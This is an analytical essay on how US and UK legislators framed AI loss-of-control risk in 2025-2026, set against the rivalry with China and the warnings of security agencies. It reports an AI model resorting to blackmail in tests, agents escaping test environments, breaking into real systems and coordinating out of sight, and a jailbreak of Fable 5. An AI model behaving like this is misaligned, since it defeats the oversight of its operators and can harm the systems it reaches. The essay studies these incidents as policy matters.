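Within a few minutes, the discussion had moved from an American model that resisted its makers to a Chinese model that might obey its makers too well. Nobody had planted the blackmail, unlike a sleeper agent, which a saboteur creates deliberately. Clark's answer was partly reasonable, since secrecy does make faults harder to find, but he represented a company that competes with Chinese developers, and Dunn had asked about that company's own product.

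Clark did something similar in his opening statement, saying of the blackmail risk, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China". His first recommendation was stronger export controls, which could reduce the danger from a careless Chinese laboratory by denying it the chips to build a powerful model, but would not make an American laboratory any safer. Clark recognised this and also asked for more federal capacity to test models for behaviour like the blackmail.

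Moran was worried about AI that conducts its own research and writes its own rules, sometimes in ways that "we can't control". He asked how the United States could best use this capability while keeping it from China. Clark replied that nobody would want a successor designed by an AI that occasionally tries blackmail, and that the country would lose the race if it neglected such problems. Moran then asked what red line America could not allow the Chinese to cross. Beall talked about AI systems rather than China, saying that the danger starts when a system can build its own successors and that the government should be testing for that. Moran "absolutely" agreed, and finished by saying that the country had to win the race.

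Tokuda first asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their systems, then whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own", could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. This was the most direct question about loss of control that day. She had run out of time, so she asked for written answers, which the published transcript does not include.

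### How members used the race argument

The usual race argument in Congress is that leadership in AI will decide the balance of power and that China is close behind and unlikely to slow down, so anything that holds back American companies helps China. Representative Dusty Johnson applied this argument to safety. He called safety and speed "conflicting values" and asked how much getting safety right would hurt America's chances. Clark compared AI to cars, which sell better because they have airbags and seat belts. When Johnson asked Mahnken whether too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down, Mahnken said, "Absolutely". Fox Business put the trade-off in its headline, *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*.

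Johnson added that the country had to get safety right and that he did not see the choice as zero-sum. Other members used the race to argue for federal rules. Darin LaHood asked how a proposed moratorium on state AI laws would affect the competition. Beall said that thousands of state bills would slow companies down, but that the public wanted guardrails and a federal standard was the best solution. He warned that a serious accident could provoke an overreaction like the one that, in his view, had deprived America of much of its nuclear energy. Seth Moulton opposed barring states from regulating, and Clark agreed that they should keep the option if Congress did not act.

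Moulton also made the only proposal for negotiation from a member. He wanted an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit extreme uses of AI, but said that "the concern is China" and that he was much less worried about Americans following the rules. Such a treaty would restrain adversaries, whereas Beall wanted to talk to China about systems that both countries might be unable to control.

Ro Khanna, a Democrat, did not mention China in his questions. He asked whether high-risk uses of AI should have to pass checks by an outside body. Clark, representing a company, said it was too early to require such checks because nobody had agreed on the tests, though he hoped for standard national-security tests within a year.

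Members used the race with China to argue for many other causes. Ritchie Torres compared it with the Manhattan Project, then used it to defend tax credits for clean energy. Shontel Brown used it to ask for job training, and Krishnamoorthi to defend immigrant scientists and research grants. Given this range, it isn't surprising that members could also use the race to support a warning about rogue AI.

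Ten months later the same committee held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". In an opening statement published by his office, Representative André Carson said the 2025 hearing had made it "very clear" that the stakes of the competition with China could not be higher. That fairly describes the chairman's message, but not Tokuda's question or half of Beall's testimony. Chan (2026), a witness at the new hearing, disputed part of the race argument in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, telling members that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the United States has more time to make its most advanced systems safe than the race argument implies, although a Chinese company could still pursue artificial general intelligence on its own.

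### The 2026 report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, published a 50-page report on American companies' use of Chinese "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download and modify (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). During a seven-month investigation, the committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings and consulted AI developers.

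Unlike the 2025 hearing, the report cites security agencies. The chairmen rely on a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued in September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog post based on the first 20 or so pages of the report, the agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had carried out "distillation" of American models on an industrial scale, probably with their government's knowledge. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. The chairmen also cite the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a technical body like Britain's AISI.

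The chairmen mainly compare AI models to Huawei's cheap equipment, which spread through American telephone networks before Congress paid $5 billion to remove it and similar equipment. They think AI will be harder to remove because companies can copy a model, rename it and build it into other products. DoorDash told them that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, though it could switch most other uses almost immediately.

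They also warn about hacking. Zhipu's newest model can build complete cyberattacks on its own, about as well as an American model that its developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Bot Mutiny cites the report's finding that spending about $4,400 to weaken the model's safeguards cut its refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. This is hostile-actor framing, because criminals or spies would be directing the attacks.

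The report comes closest to discussing misalignment in the last of its five findings, that Chinese models can behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Bot Mutiny reports that the evidence includes research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. This could be sabotage planted by a developer, or it could be misalignment that arose as an unintended side effect of training the models to avoid those subjects. An American company using the code would face the same security risk in either case.

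In their foreword, the chairmen favour a political explanation. They write that a company adopting a model also takes on the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it, and that these people increasingly "answer to Beijing". This assumes that developers succeed in giving a model the priorities they want. Researchers who study misalignment worry that developers do not, and the blackmail experiment Clark had described to Moolenaar's committee was an American example of this failure.

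Most of the known recommendations depend on where a model comes from. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and an American programme to build open-weight alternatives. The chairmen also want a standard for recording a model's origin, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the components in an AI product. This list could help a company find and replace a faulty model from any country.

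The American programme might make loss of control harder to deal with. The chairmen object that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model because its weights are public, but anyone could do the same to an American model with public weights. If the developer later found a dangerous fault, it could not recall the copies. The chairmen want American companies to have a cheap alternative to Chinese technology, but a model kept on its developer's servers would lack much of what makes the Chinese models attractive.

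### Whether the China frame hides the danger

Two Republicans and two Democrats raised loss of control at the 2025 hearing, even though the chairman had called it to discuss an arms race. Talk of China did not stop them from raising the subject, but it did affect where the conversation went next. Dunn's question about an American model led to an answer about Chinese ones, and Moran treated AI that people could not control as something for America to master first.

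There is less evidence that the rivalry made the subject respectable. That explanation fits Tokuda, who used China and Russia to introduce a question about every country, and perhaps Moran. Dunn and Krishnamoorthi did not seem to need China as an excuse. Both asked about experiments that Anthropic had published about its own models, which would have been just as disturbing at a hearing on consumer protection. The experiments may have given them a reputable source for a fear usually associated with films, as McCallum's speech did for some peers.

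The contrast between the hearing and the 2026 report supports the suspicion about security officials less than it first seems to. Members cited no security officials at the hearing and spoke several times about loss of control, while the chairmen cited three agencies in the report and concentrated on Beijing. But the chairmen were already concerned about Chinese companies copying American models when they announced the investigation in April, in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). The agencies published the advisory more than four months later, so it gave the chairmen evidence for a case they were already making. The classified briefings could have influenced them earlier, but Moolenaar had been talking about a new Cold War since at least June 2025.

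## The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company switched them off for everyone. The department feared that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use them. Within four days, legislators in Washington and London were treating the withdrawal as a security matter, but they hardly quoted security officials, who had said little about it.

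### From the executive order to the shutdown

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on early government access to powerful models. He gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered after consulting other officials, using classified tests of how good the models are at cyber operations. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

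The order therefore gave a security official a formal role in overseeing AI, but only for models with advanced hacking abilities. Trump wrote about external threats, namely criminals who use AI to break into computers and theft by adversaries. He did not mention loss of control or misalignment.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with things like hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for cyber defence.

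At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required the company to get an export licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality immediately, so it shut out all of them.

Lutnick relaxed the rule for Mythos 5 on 26 June, exempting certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff. On the same day OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

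### The reason and the missing evidence

Reuters, which saw a copy of Lutnick's letter, reported in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that he justified the order by the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. Officials gave Anthropic a more specific reason orally. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, they believed someone had found a "jailbreak" for Fable 5, a way of getting round its safeguards.

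Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the jailbreak to researchers at Amazon, who prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

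Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The company reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did consider the old safeguards that strong, it is harder to see why the department needed to act within hours.

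Lutnick, who gave the reason for the withdrawal, was in effect a trade minister and not a security official. Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director, joined a meeting with Anthropic on 15 June. Trump told Axios (2026) that the company had been a national security threat. In the same interview, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026), he said that he no longer saw it as one and that it had "behaved very responsibly". Trump was judging the company's conduct, whereas Lutnick's letter was about who might use its products.

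The government did not publish the letter or the reason for it, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out in June. It also did not explain why it later lifted the controls, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* could not establish which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. In early August, officials reportedly finished the framework that Trump had ordered but kept it private, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

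### How Congress responded

Congress had little say in the decision. Lutnick already had a 2018 law to rely on, so he did not have to persuade an audience first, the step securitisation theory would expect. Members of Congress became an audience only afterwards, and many were not persuaded.

CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order* reported the first reactions on 16 June. Senator Angus King called the order "pretty extreme" and wanted to see the basis for it. He was suspicious because of the administration's earlier dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Mark Warner also raised that dispute. Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on cybersecurity, had not been briefed and withheld judgement.

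Andrew Garbarino was the most sympathetic to the administration. He thought it was right to treat advanced cyber capabilities as a security issue, since foreign adversaries and criminals were "actively looking for ways to weaponize these tools", but he also worried that the response might hurt American companies and network defenders. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on Garbarino's committee, complained that political appointees were making decisions that experts should make.

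None of them cited a security official. Garbarino could talk about adversaries without citing one, and Rounds had not received a briefing he could quote. Two days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Sam Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). These four members cited no security official either. They asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence risk, the technical tests behind the finding and the names of the bodies that had carried out the tests. They also asked whether other models, including freely downloadable ones, had the same capability.

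In this case, legislators asked the executive to prove that there was a hostile actor. Lutnick may have named foreign military intelligence partly because one of the legal powers he used required it. If so, the framing came as much from the law as from any agency's assessment.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, answered some questions from the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that Pramila Jayapal asked him about a newspaper story that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm the story, but said the decision came from "our evaluation of the risks" and not from a phone call. He said CAISI was the body that assessed models. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter, and said the law did not require them to.

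The fullest response came on 4 August, in a letter from Warner and four other Democratic senators to six senior officials. By then OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's network without being told to. In *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, the senators put this incident ahead of the withdrawal of Anthropic's models. They said they supported action against hostile users of AI and also wanted to reduce the "risks posed by misalignment in the models themselves".

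The five senators stated both dangers plainly without quoting an intelligence chief. But most of their letter is about their fear that sudden, secret restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models. They noted that one blacklisted Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the June order. They even used the OpenAI incident to support this argument, writing that the company OpenAI's models attacked had turned to a Chinese model to investigate because American ones refused to help.

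The senators ended with nine requests. They asked about the standards for restricting a model, the legal authority, each agency's role (including the NSA's), and how a company could appeal. Last, they asked whether the administration's actions were helping China. None of the requests mentioned misalignment, so an official could have answered them all in full without saying how the government would recognise a misaligned model.

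### The Lords question of 16 June

The House of Lords took up the withdrawal on the day CyberScoop was collecting reactions in Washington. Baroness Kidron had obtained a private notice question, which lets a peer raise an urgent matter with a minister at short notice. Her question, as listed in the Lords Whips' *Speakers' Lists for Debates* (2026), was what the American restriction meant for the United Kingdom's security and what "alternative sovereign UK systems or partnerships" the government was pursuing. In January, Kidron had told peers that she was worried about British dependence on American suppliers.

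Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister, began by citing AISI's early access to both models and £1.6 billion for British AI. Nine peers then questioned her. The table sorts their questions, taken from the Hansard text on Parallel Parliament, into five concerns: safeguards that users could bypass, cyber attack, dependence on US companies (including calls for British alternatives), alignment, and legal powers.

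| Question | Concern | Minister's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Kidron: will AISI draw up red lines for a promised AI bill, and is reliance on US companies a weakness? | Dependence, cyber attack, legal powers | AISI's testing, alignment, British AI hardware, existing regulators |
| Can AISI work closely with its US counterparts? | Safeguards | AISI tested both models; ministers are in touch with Washington |
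| Should AISI have the power to delay or prevent a launch? | Safeguards, legal powers | Cyber advice to companies; existing regulators |
| What more can the government do about AI-assisted cyber threats and scams? | Cyber attack | Guidance from the NCSC and AISI |
| Lord Tarassenko: will the government pay for a British model? | Dependence | The investment fund; she will ask the department |
| What does "sovereign AI" mean? | Dependence | British strength in key parts of the supply chain |
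| Is Anthropic fixing the jailbreak, and would the US then lift the controls? | Safeguards, cyber attack | AISI gives developers feedback; no comment on US decisions |
| How will Britain attract the best AI researchers? | Dependence | Investment, computing power and visas |
| Could a public-private partnership fund a British AI body? | Dependence | Strength in the supply chain again |

Five of the nine questions were about dependence, three about cyber attack, three about safeguards and two about legal powers, with some touching on more than one topic. No peer asked about alignment. Lloyd raised it herself in her answer to Kidron, when she said that AISI "is also looking closely at the question of alignment". She added that the government particularly supported this work, then moved on to computer chips, and no one followed up on alignment.

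Ten of the thirteen speakers in Lord Fairfax's January debate, whose title question quoted MI5, raised loss of control. In June none of the nine questioners clearly did. Kidron came closest when she said that such systems could break any other AI system and put critical industries "into meltdown", but she did not say whether a person would be directing them. Most of the difference is probably because Fairfax had asked about keeping AI controllable, while Kidron asked about an ally cutting off access. A short round of questions also leaves less room for digression than a debate.

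Speakers said almost as little about hostile states as about uncontrolled machines. Reuters had already reported Lutnick's fear of Chinese and Russian military intelligence, but nobody in the chamber mentioned it. Tarassenko said only that Britain should not rely on Chinese open-source models "for obvious reasons". One peer defended the American government, saying it had acted urgently on security flaws and had no hidden agenda.

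Lloyd was the only speaker to cite a security agency, the NCSC, and she did so twice. The first mention is more revealing, because the second answered a question about cyber threats, where the NCSC was an obvious agency to cite. In the first exchange, a peer claimed that AISI had found ways round the models' safeguards before the launch, including ways to extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The peer wanted AISI to have a legal power to stop such launches. Lloyd replied that AISI and the NCSC had advised companies on protecting themselves, and that basic precautions would make many of the new capabilities less effective.

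Her reply moved the discussion from restraining the developer to defending its potential victims. This resembles the suspected effect of citing security agencies, but the citation did not displace loss of control, because the peer had been worried about misuse too. A minister who didn't want to promise legislation could point to work the NCSC was already doing.

Peers and members of Congress saw different threats in the same event. Members of Congress argued about whether foreign spies posed a real danger and whether the government's reaction would help Chinese companies, while peers saw a danger that the United States could deprive Britain of an important technology in an afternoon. According to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'*, a later report by MPs also concluded that the restrictions showed the risk of relying on allies for critical technology.

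As a remedy, members of Congress mostly wanted the executive to publish its rules and evidence, while peers mostly wanted Britain to build more of its own AI. A British model would protect hospitals and businesses from an American export order, but it could be misaligned like any other model. When peers asked about AI legislation on 16 July, the minister pointed to a forthcoming "regulation for growth Bill", according to Parallel Parliament.

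### Whether the powers would reach a misaligned model

The powers used in June would have been a poor fit if Anthropic's testers had found Fable 5 deceiving them and copying itself to other machines, with no spy or criminal involved. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in certain countries, so it doesn't apply without a suspected user of that kind.

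The other ground is wider. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and Mayer Brown's account of this power does not mention any requirement that someone be suspected of misuse. A Commerce Secretary could perhaps argue that a model nobody can control is such a technology. But an export control only restricts who receives something, so Anthropic's American employees could have kept running the model in the company's own data centres, where a model that resists its developers would first be dangerous.

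Even the control on customers is legally doubtful. Mayer Brown points out that the department had long held that using software over the internet, without receiving its underlying technology or source code, is not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given the department authority over remote access, which suggests that some members thought it had none. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

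In practice, the order took Fable 5 away from everyone for more than two weeks, so it would have kept a misaligned model from the public for that long. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, speculated that people worried about existential risk might welcome the order because it could slow AI development. This is the kind of accidental benefit that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe. But the benefit depended on Anthropic being unable to check nationality. A company that expects another such order has good reason to build those checks, and could then keep serving Americans.

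The executive order might help officials catch a misaligned model earlier, because they could notice it deceiving them during 30 days of access. They would get that access only if the developer agreed and the NSA director had judged the model capable enough at cyber operations. The access is also tied to a planned release, so a developer could use a model internally for months without offering it to officials. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised wider access for evaluating its models' capabilities and testing their guardrails, but neither necessarily shows what a model would do when nobody has asked it to misbehave.

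Officials can also pressure companies informally. Kessler told Representative Ami Bera that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if they ignored the voluntary route. An official could make the same threat over misalignment, but only if they were looking for it and thought it was part of their job. A company might well give in without testing the law in court.

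British ministers had no comparable power. AISI had tested both models before their release, but with Anthropic's consent. On 16 June, one peer proposed a legal power to stop a model's launch. This would come closest to covering the imagined case, because it would depend on how dangerous the model was and not on who might use it. Lloyd replied, as ministers had in January, that existing regulators should deal with AI risks in their own sectors.

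## The Commons after the AI incidents of summer 2026

Peers who warned about loss of control in January 2026 had to argue from stress tests and predictions. By September, MPs could point to AI agents that had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Several MPs, and eventually the Prime Minister, then raised the issue of human control of AI, but they seldom relied on security agencies to make the case. Ken McCallum gave a second warning about AI in October. A Commons committee cited it the next month, but only for his remarks about people misusing the technology.

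### What the agents did

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, described the incidents in a written statement on 7 September. They all began in much the same way. An operator gave an AI agent a task, usually with some rules or details about its environment, and left it to work for hours or days with little or no further human involvement. The agent decided for itself how to do the task.

Some agents got round technical controls, and one exploited a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. Agents reached real-world systems they were not supposed to access. They also set up their own channels to coordinate, in one case involving hundreds of agents over several days. Sometimes they tried to get real people to do things the agents' operators had not intended. Narayan gave the example of uploading malicious code to the internet.

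The reports came from OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, which had an incident of its own. No intelligence agency had to uncover anything.

The minister also gave reasons not to panic. All the incidents arose in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced, and AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. Some operators had misconfigured the environment or set a task impossible to complete as instructed. Some models had been told they were in a simulation and still operated on that assumption after they reached the real internet.

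Whether this was loss of control depends on how strictly one defines the term. The agents acted outside human oversight, but AISI, at least, could still stop its own agents and halted all the relevant work once it detected the problem. The incidents also don't fit neatly into the category of misalignment, since the agents were pursuing tasks people had given them, but with methods nobody had wanted.

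Narayan cited the NCSC to reassure Parliament. He wrote that the controls the agency already recommended for AI agents, together with thorough monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. The passage is about uncontrolled AI, with no hostile actor involved, but citing the agency this way turns a question about how AI systems behave into one about whether their operators followed good security practice.

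AISI's tests had tracked how long a cyber task the leading models could be relied on to finish. From late 2024 that length doubled every five months, and the newest models were well ahead of the trend. He wrote that controls would have to improve too, and that there could be a significant risk to public safety and national security if they fell behind. He added that the organisations affected had all met their own countries' cyber security standards, so the danger was not confined to those with weak defences.

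### What ministers promised

Most of the promised action was cyber defence. Narayan listed £210 million for the security of public services, £90 million over three years for the wider economy, and a bill to better protect essential services from cyber attack. The NCSC was leading work on a national defence scheme called Cyber Shield. A further £115 million would pay for two new programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one to give the government a way to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

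That last programme is the only one of these that directly addresses the summer's incidents, and it would start work only after an agent had gone wrong. Narayan said he would consider whether to strengthen protections for autonomous systems through existing cyber-security rules and guidance. He announced no new legal duty on AI developers to keep control of their models.

The statement fits awkwardly with the idea that measures follow framing, because he described loss of control and then mostly offered protection against hackers, probably because the cyber programmes already existed. Good defences would also help against a runaway agent, since it has to break into a system as a criminal does, but they do nothing to make the agent behave better.

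By 15 September, more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), the government said a ban was not the right approach. In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, chairman of the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, Narayan (2026) welcomed the committee's plan to take evidence on trust and AI security when Parliament returned.

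### McCallum's second warning

McCallum gave his annual threat update on 13 October 2026, almost exactly a year after the speech that peers had quoted. He said that AI was already "supercharging" the contest between cyber attackers and defenders, and could produce propaganda tailored to each person. He also said that MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use it to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods, and that AI-guided drones added "a new twist".

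He worried most that AI could change the threat from existing biological weapons or even help to create new ones, though this had not happened yet. Dr Filippa Lentzos of King's College London thought the more immediate concern was states and well-resourced groups. She told the Guardian that AI amplifies expertise people already have, and that know-how, materials, equipment and delivery remain serious obstacles.

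McCallum also talked about AI as an opponent in its own right. Constantin (2026), in *MI5 opens an AI threat centre as OpenAI tells MPs more may*, quotes him as saying that human history offers "no experience of facing an actor which is smarter than we are". In 2025 he had said that AI might do harm without ever meaning to. This time he called it an "actor", a word intelligence officers normally use for a person or a state, which makes AI easier to fit into the work of an agency built to deal with adversaries. The line was also far more quotable than anything in his earlier speech.

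McCallum announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC) to "separate the bluster from the realities". It sits inside MI5, which already has similar centres for terrorism and state threats, and draws on experts from AISI, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency. Asked how it would work, he said it would give the government "a single version of the truth", where departments might otherwise offer competing views.

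AITAC could change what it means to cite MI5 on AI. AISI is the only one of the three outside bodies that studies how AI systems escape human control, so a future MI5 warning on that subject may be an AISI finding issued under MI5's better-known name. But a single agreed assessment gives whoever writes it more influence over which threats ministers hear about. If MI5's usual concerns with terrorists and hostile states shaped the centre's priorities, the displacement that some writers suspect could happen inside Whitehall, before any legislator quoted an agency. Nothing about the centre's membership suggests that this has happened so far.

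Most press coverage led with the misuse of AI. CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) opened with state and terrorist threats that AI could make worse. Khanna (2026), in *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*, highlighted cyber security and terrorists' use of AI. Adler (2026), in *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat*, wrote that the speech read like the script of a spy film, citing terrorists, drones and bioweapons as examples. Reuters included AI in a list of threats that began with Russia.

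Constantin was an exception, beginning with the sentence about an actor smarter than people. A week later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* focused on how society as a whole should respond, and criticised McCallum for barely mentioning online echo chambers.

In 2025 The Independent opened its report with rogue AI, but an MP who followed the 2026 speech only through the news would probably have come away thinking about bioweapons and drones.

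### A hearing on the same day

Byrne's committee held its hearing on the afternoon of McCallum's speech. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists three panels of witnesses. The first had four AI researchers, including Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress. The second had policy chiefs from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the third had the director of AISI and two senior civil servants. Nobody from MI5 or the NCSC gave evidence.

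OpenAI told the MPs that more incidents involving rogue AI might come to light. Constantin reports that the company's answer included the words "I cannot assure the committee". The admission probably carried more weight than it would have from a campaigner, because OpenAI had good commercial reasons to sound confident.

The hearing and the speech fell on the same day, but the committee was not responding to MI5, since Byrne had been planning the hearing for weeks. The hearing is another event whose effect on MPs is hard to separate from the speech's.

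### The committee's report

The committee published its findings on 18 November. Its eleven members, seven of them Labour, two Conservative and two Liberal Democrat, wrote in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the most capable models were advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. They identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements:

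1. Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. The government has no legal right of access to models.
3. Companies' safety claims lack independent verification.
4. Controls on training, containment and the use of models before release are too weak.
5. Developers need not produce evidence of safety before a release.
6. They need not report incidents either.
7. The government has no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.
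8. There are too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse.
9. The rules on liability and redress are inadequate.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The fourth gap matters most for loss of control, because all the summer's incidents took place in testing or development. A government that could only examine models about to be released to customers would have missed every one of them. The power to stop deployment would not be enough by itself either, because an agent might break out during a test, before its developer had deployed it.

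The committee praised AISI but pointed out that it is not a regulator. It depends on companies' cooperation, so it has no guarantee of seeing a model before release or hearing about an incident. There is also no guarantee that anyone will act when it disagrees with a company about a model's safety. Peers had made the same complaint in January. The committee wanted the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide how much risk is acceptable.

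Its members also set out five broad approaches that might be needed together: targeted laws for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, an international convention on AI safety, and a law making it a crime to misuse models for harm. Only the last is directed specifically at hostile actors.

In the third paragraph of the first chapter, the MPs cite McCallum's October speech as evidence that "rogue actors" are interested in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons. They do not mention the smarter opponent there. In the next paragraph they list loss of control among several harms that may outpace people's ability to respond, but they do not attribute the point to MI5.

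In January the House of Lords Library had done the reverse, reproducing McCallum's remarks about control and leaving out those about terrorists and states. A plausible explanation for the difference is that the MPs had other evidence about control by then. They had spent an afternoon questioning researchers, developers and the head of AISI about it, so they could use the head of MI5 for the subject he is most obviously an expert in. Press coverage is unlikely to explain the difference, because the committee's footnote refers to a particular section of MI5's own text.

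The committee's main argument for regulation was economic. It wrote that Britain would get the full benefit of AI only if people trusted it, and that agents had damaged that trust by breaking out of tests and into government systems. In the Lords, ministers had talked about growth when peers asked about control. The committee instead used growth as a reason to ask for controls, and relied little on national security arguments.

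### Ben Lake's debate

The day after the report came out, Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake led a debate on advanced AI in the Commons chamber. MPs had discussed AI safety in Westminster Hall in December 2025, but this was the first debate in the chamber on regulating advanced systems, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026).

Lake wanted the government to restrict the development of "runaway machine intelligence" and to bring in binding rules for the most powerful systems. He also wanted Britain to use its 2027 G20 presidency to lead international cooperation, since such systems do not stop at national borders.

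Before the debate, Davies spoke about AI systems that had hacked companies and breached government systems. He also cited an engineer, recently departed from Anthropic, who thought superintelligent AI could threaten humanity's existence within the decade. In his account of his case, Davies adds that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all disclosed unsanctioned behaviour by their own systems, and that agents had breached government systems in Australia and the United States. He calls this a threat to national security but quotes no security official who says so.

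Legislators can also talk about hostile actors without relying on a spy chief. On the same day another MP, the Liberal Democrat Victoria Collins, asked in a written question which aspects of AI security the government would prioritise during its G20 presidency. She cited no source and suggested the cyber security of AI systems, the use of AI in cyber attacks, and the resilience of critical infrastructure. In a reply of 27 November, published on the UK Parliament website, the Foreign Office minister promised international action on the most critical risks of frontier AI but did not address any of her three suggestions.

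### The Prime Minister and the AISI letter

Burnham gave evidence on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, in which the chairs of the Commons select committees question the Prime Minister. Byrne said MPs had worried for some time that AI would give criminals and adversaries "a new toolkit", but the urgent debate of the past month was about companies using AI to improve AI without humans in the loop. He said this created a new risk of loss of control. The shift from hostile actors to uncontrolled systems therefore came from an MP, who asked about defences against both.

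The Prime Minister answered by quoting a letter he had received the day before from two AISI directors, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). In the first extract, the directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, with evidence that this was speeding up development. If AI could build more capable AI without human involvement, each generation could produce the next. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and the directors said it was highly uncertain how far it would go. In the second extract, they said they believed, again with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

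The letter also addressed misalignment more directly. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight and Calls for a Global*, quotes the directors as writing that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. Burnham read aloud the passages about speed and control, which are easier to explain to a committee in a minute or two. The part he left out arguably describes the more basic problem, because a model that reliably did what its developers wanted would be much less worrying however quickly it improved.

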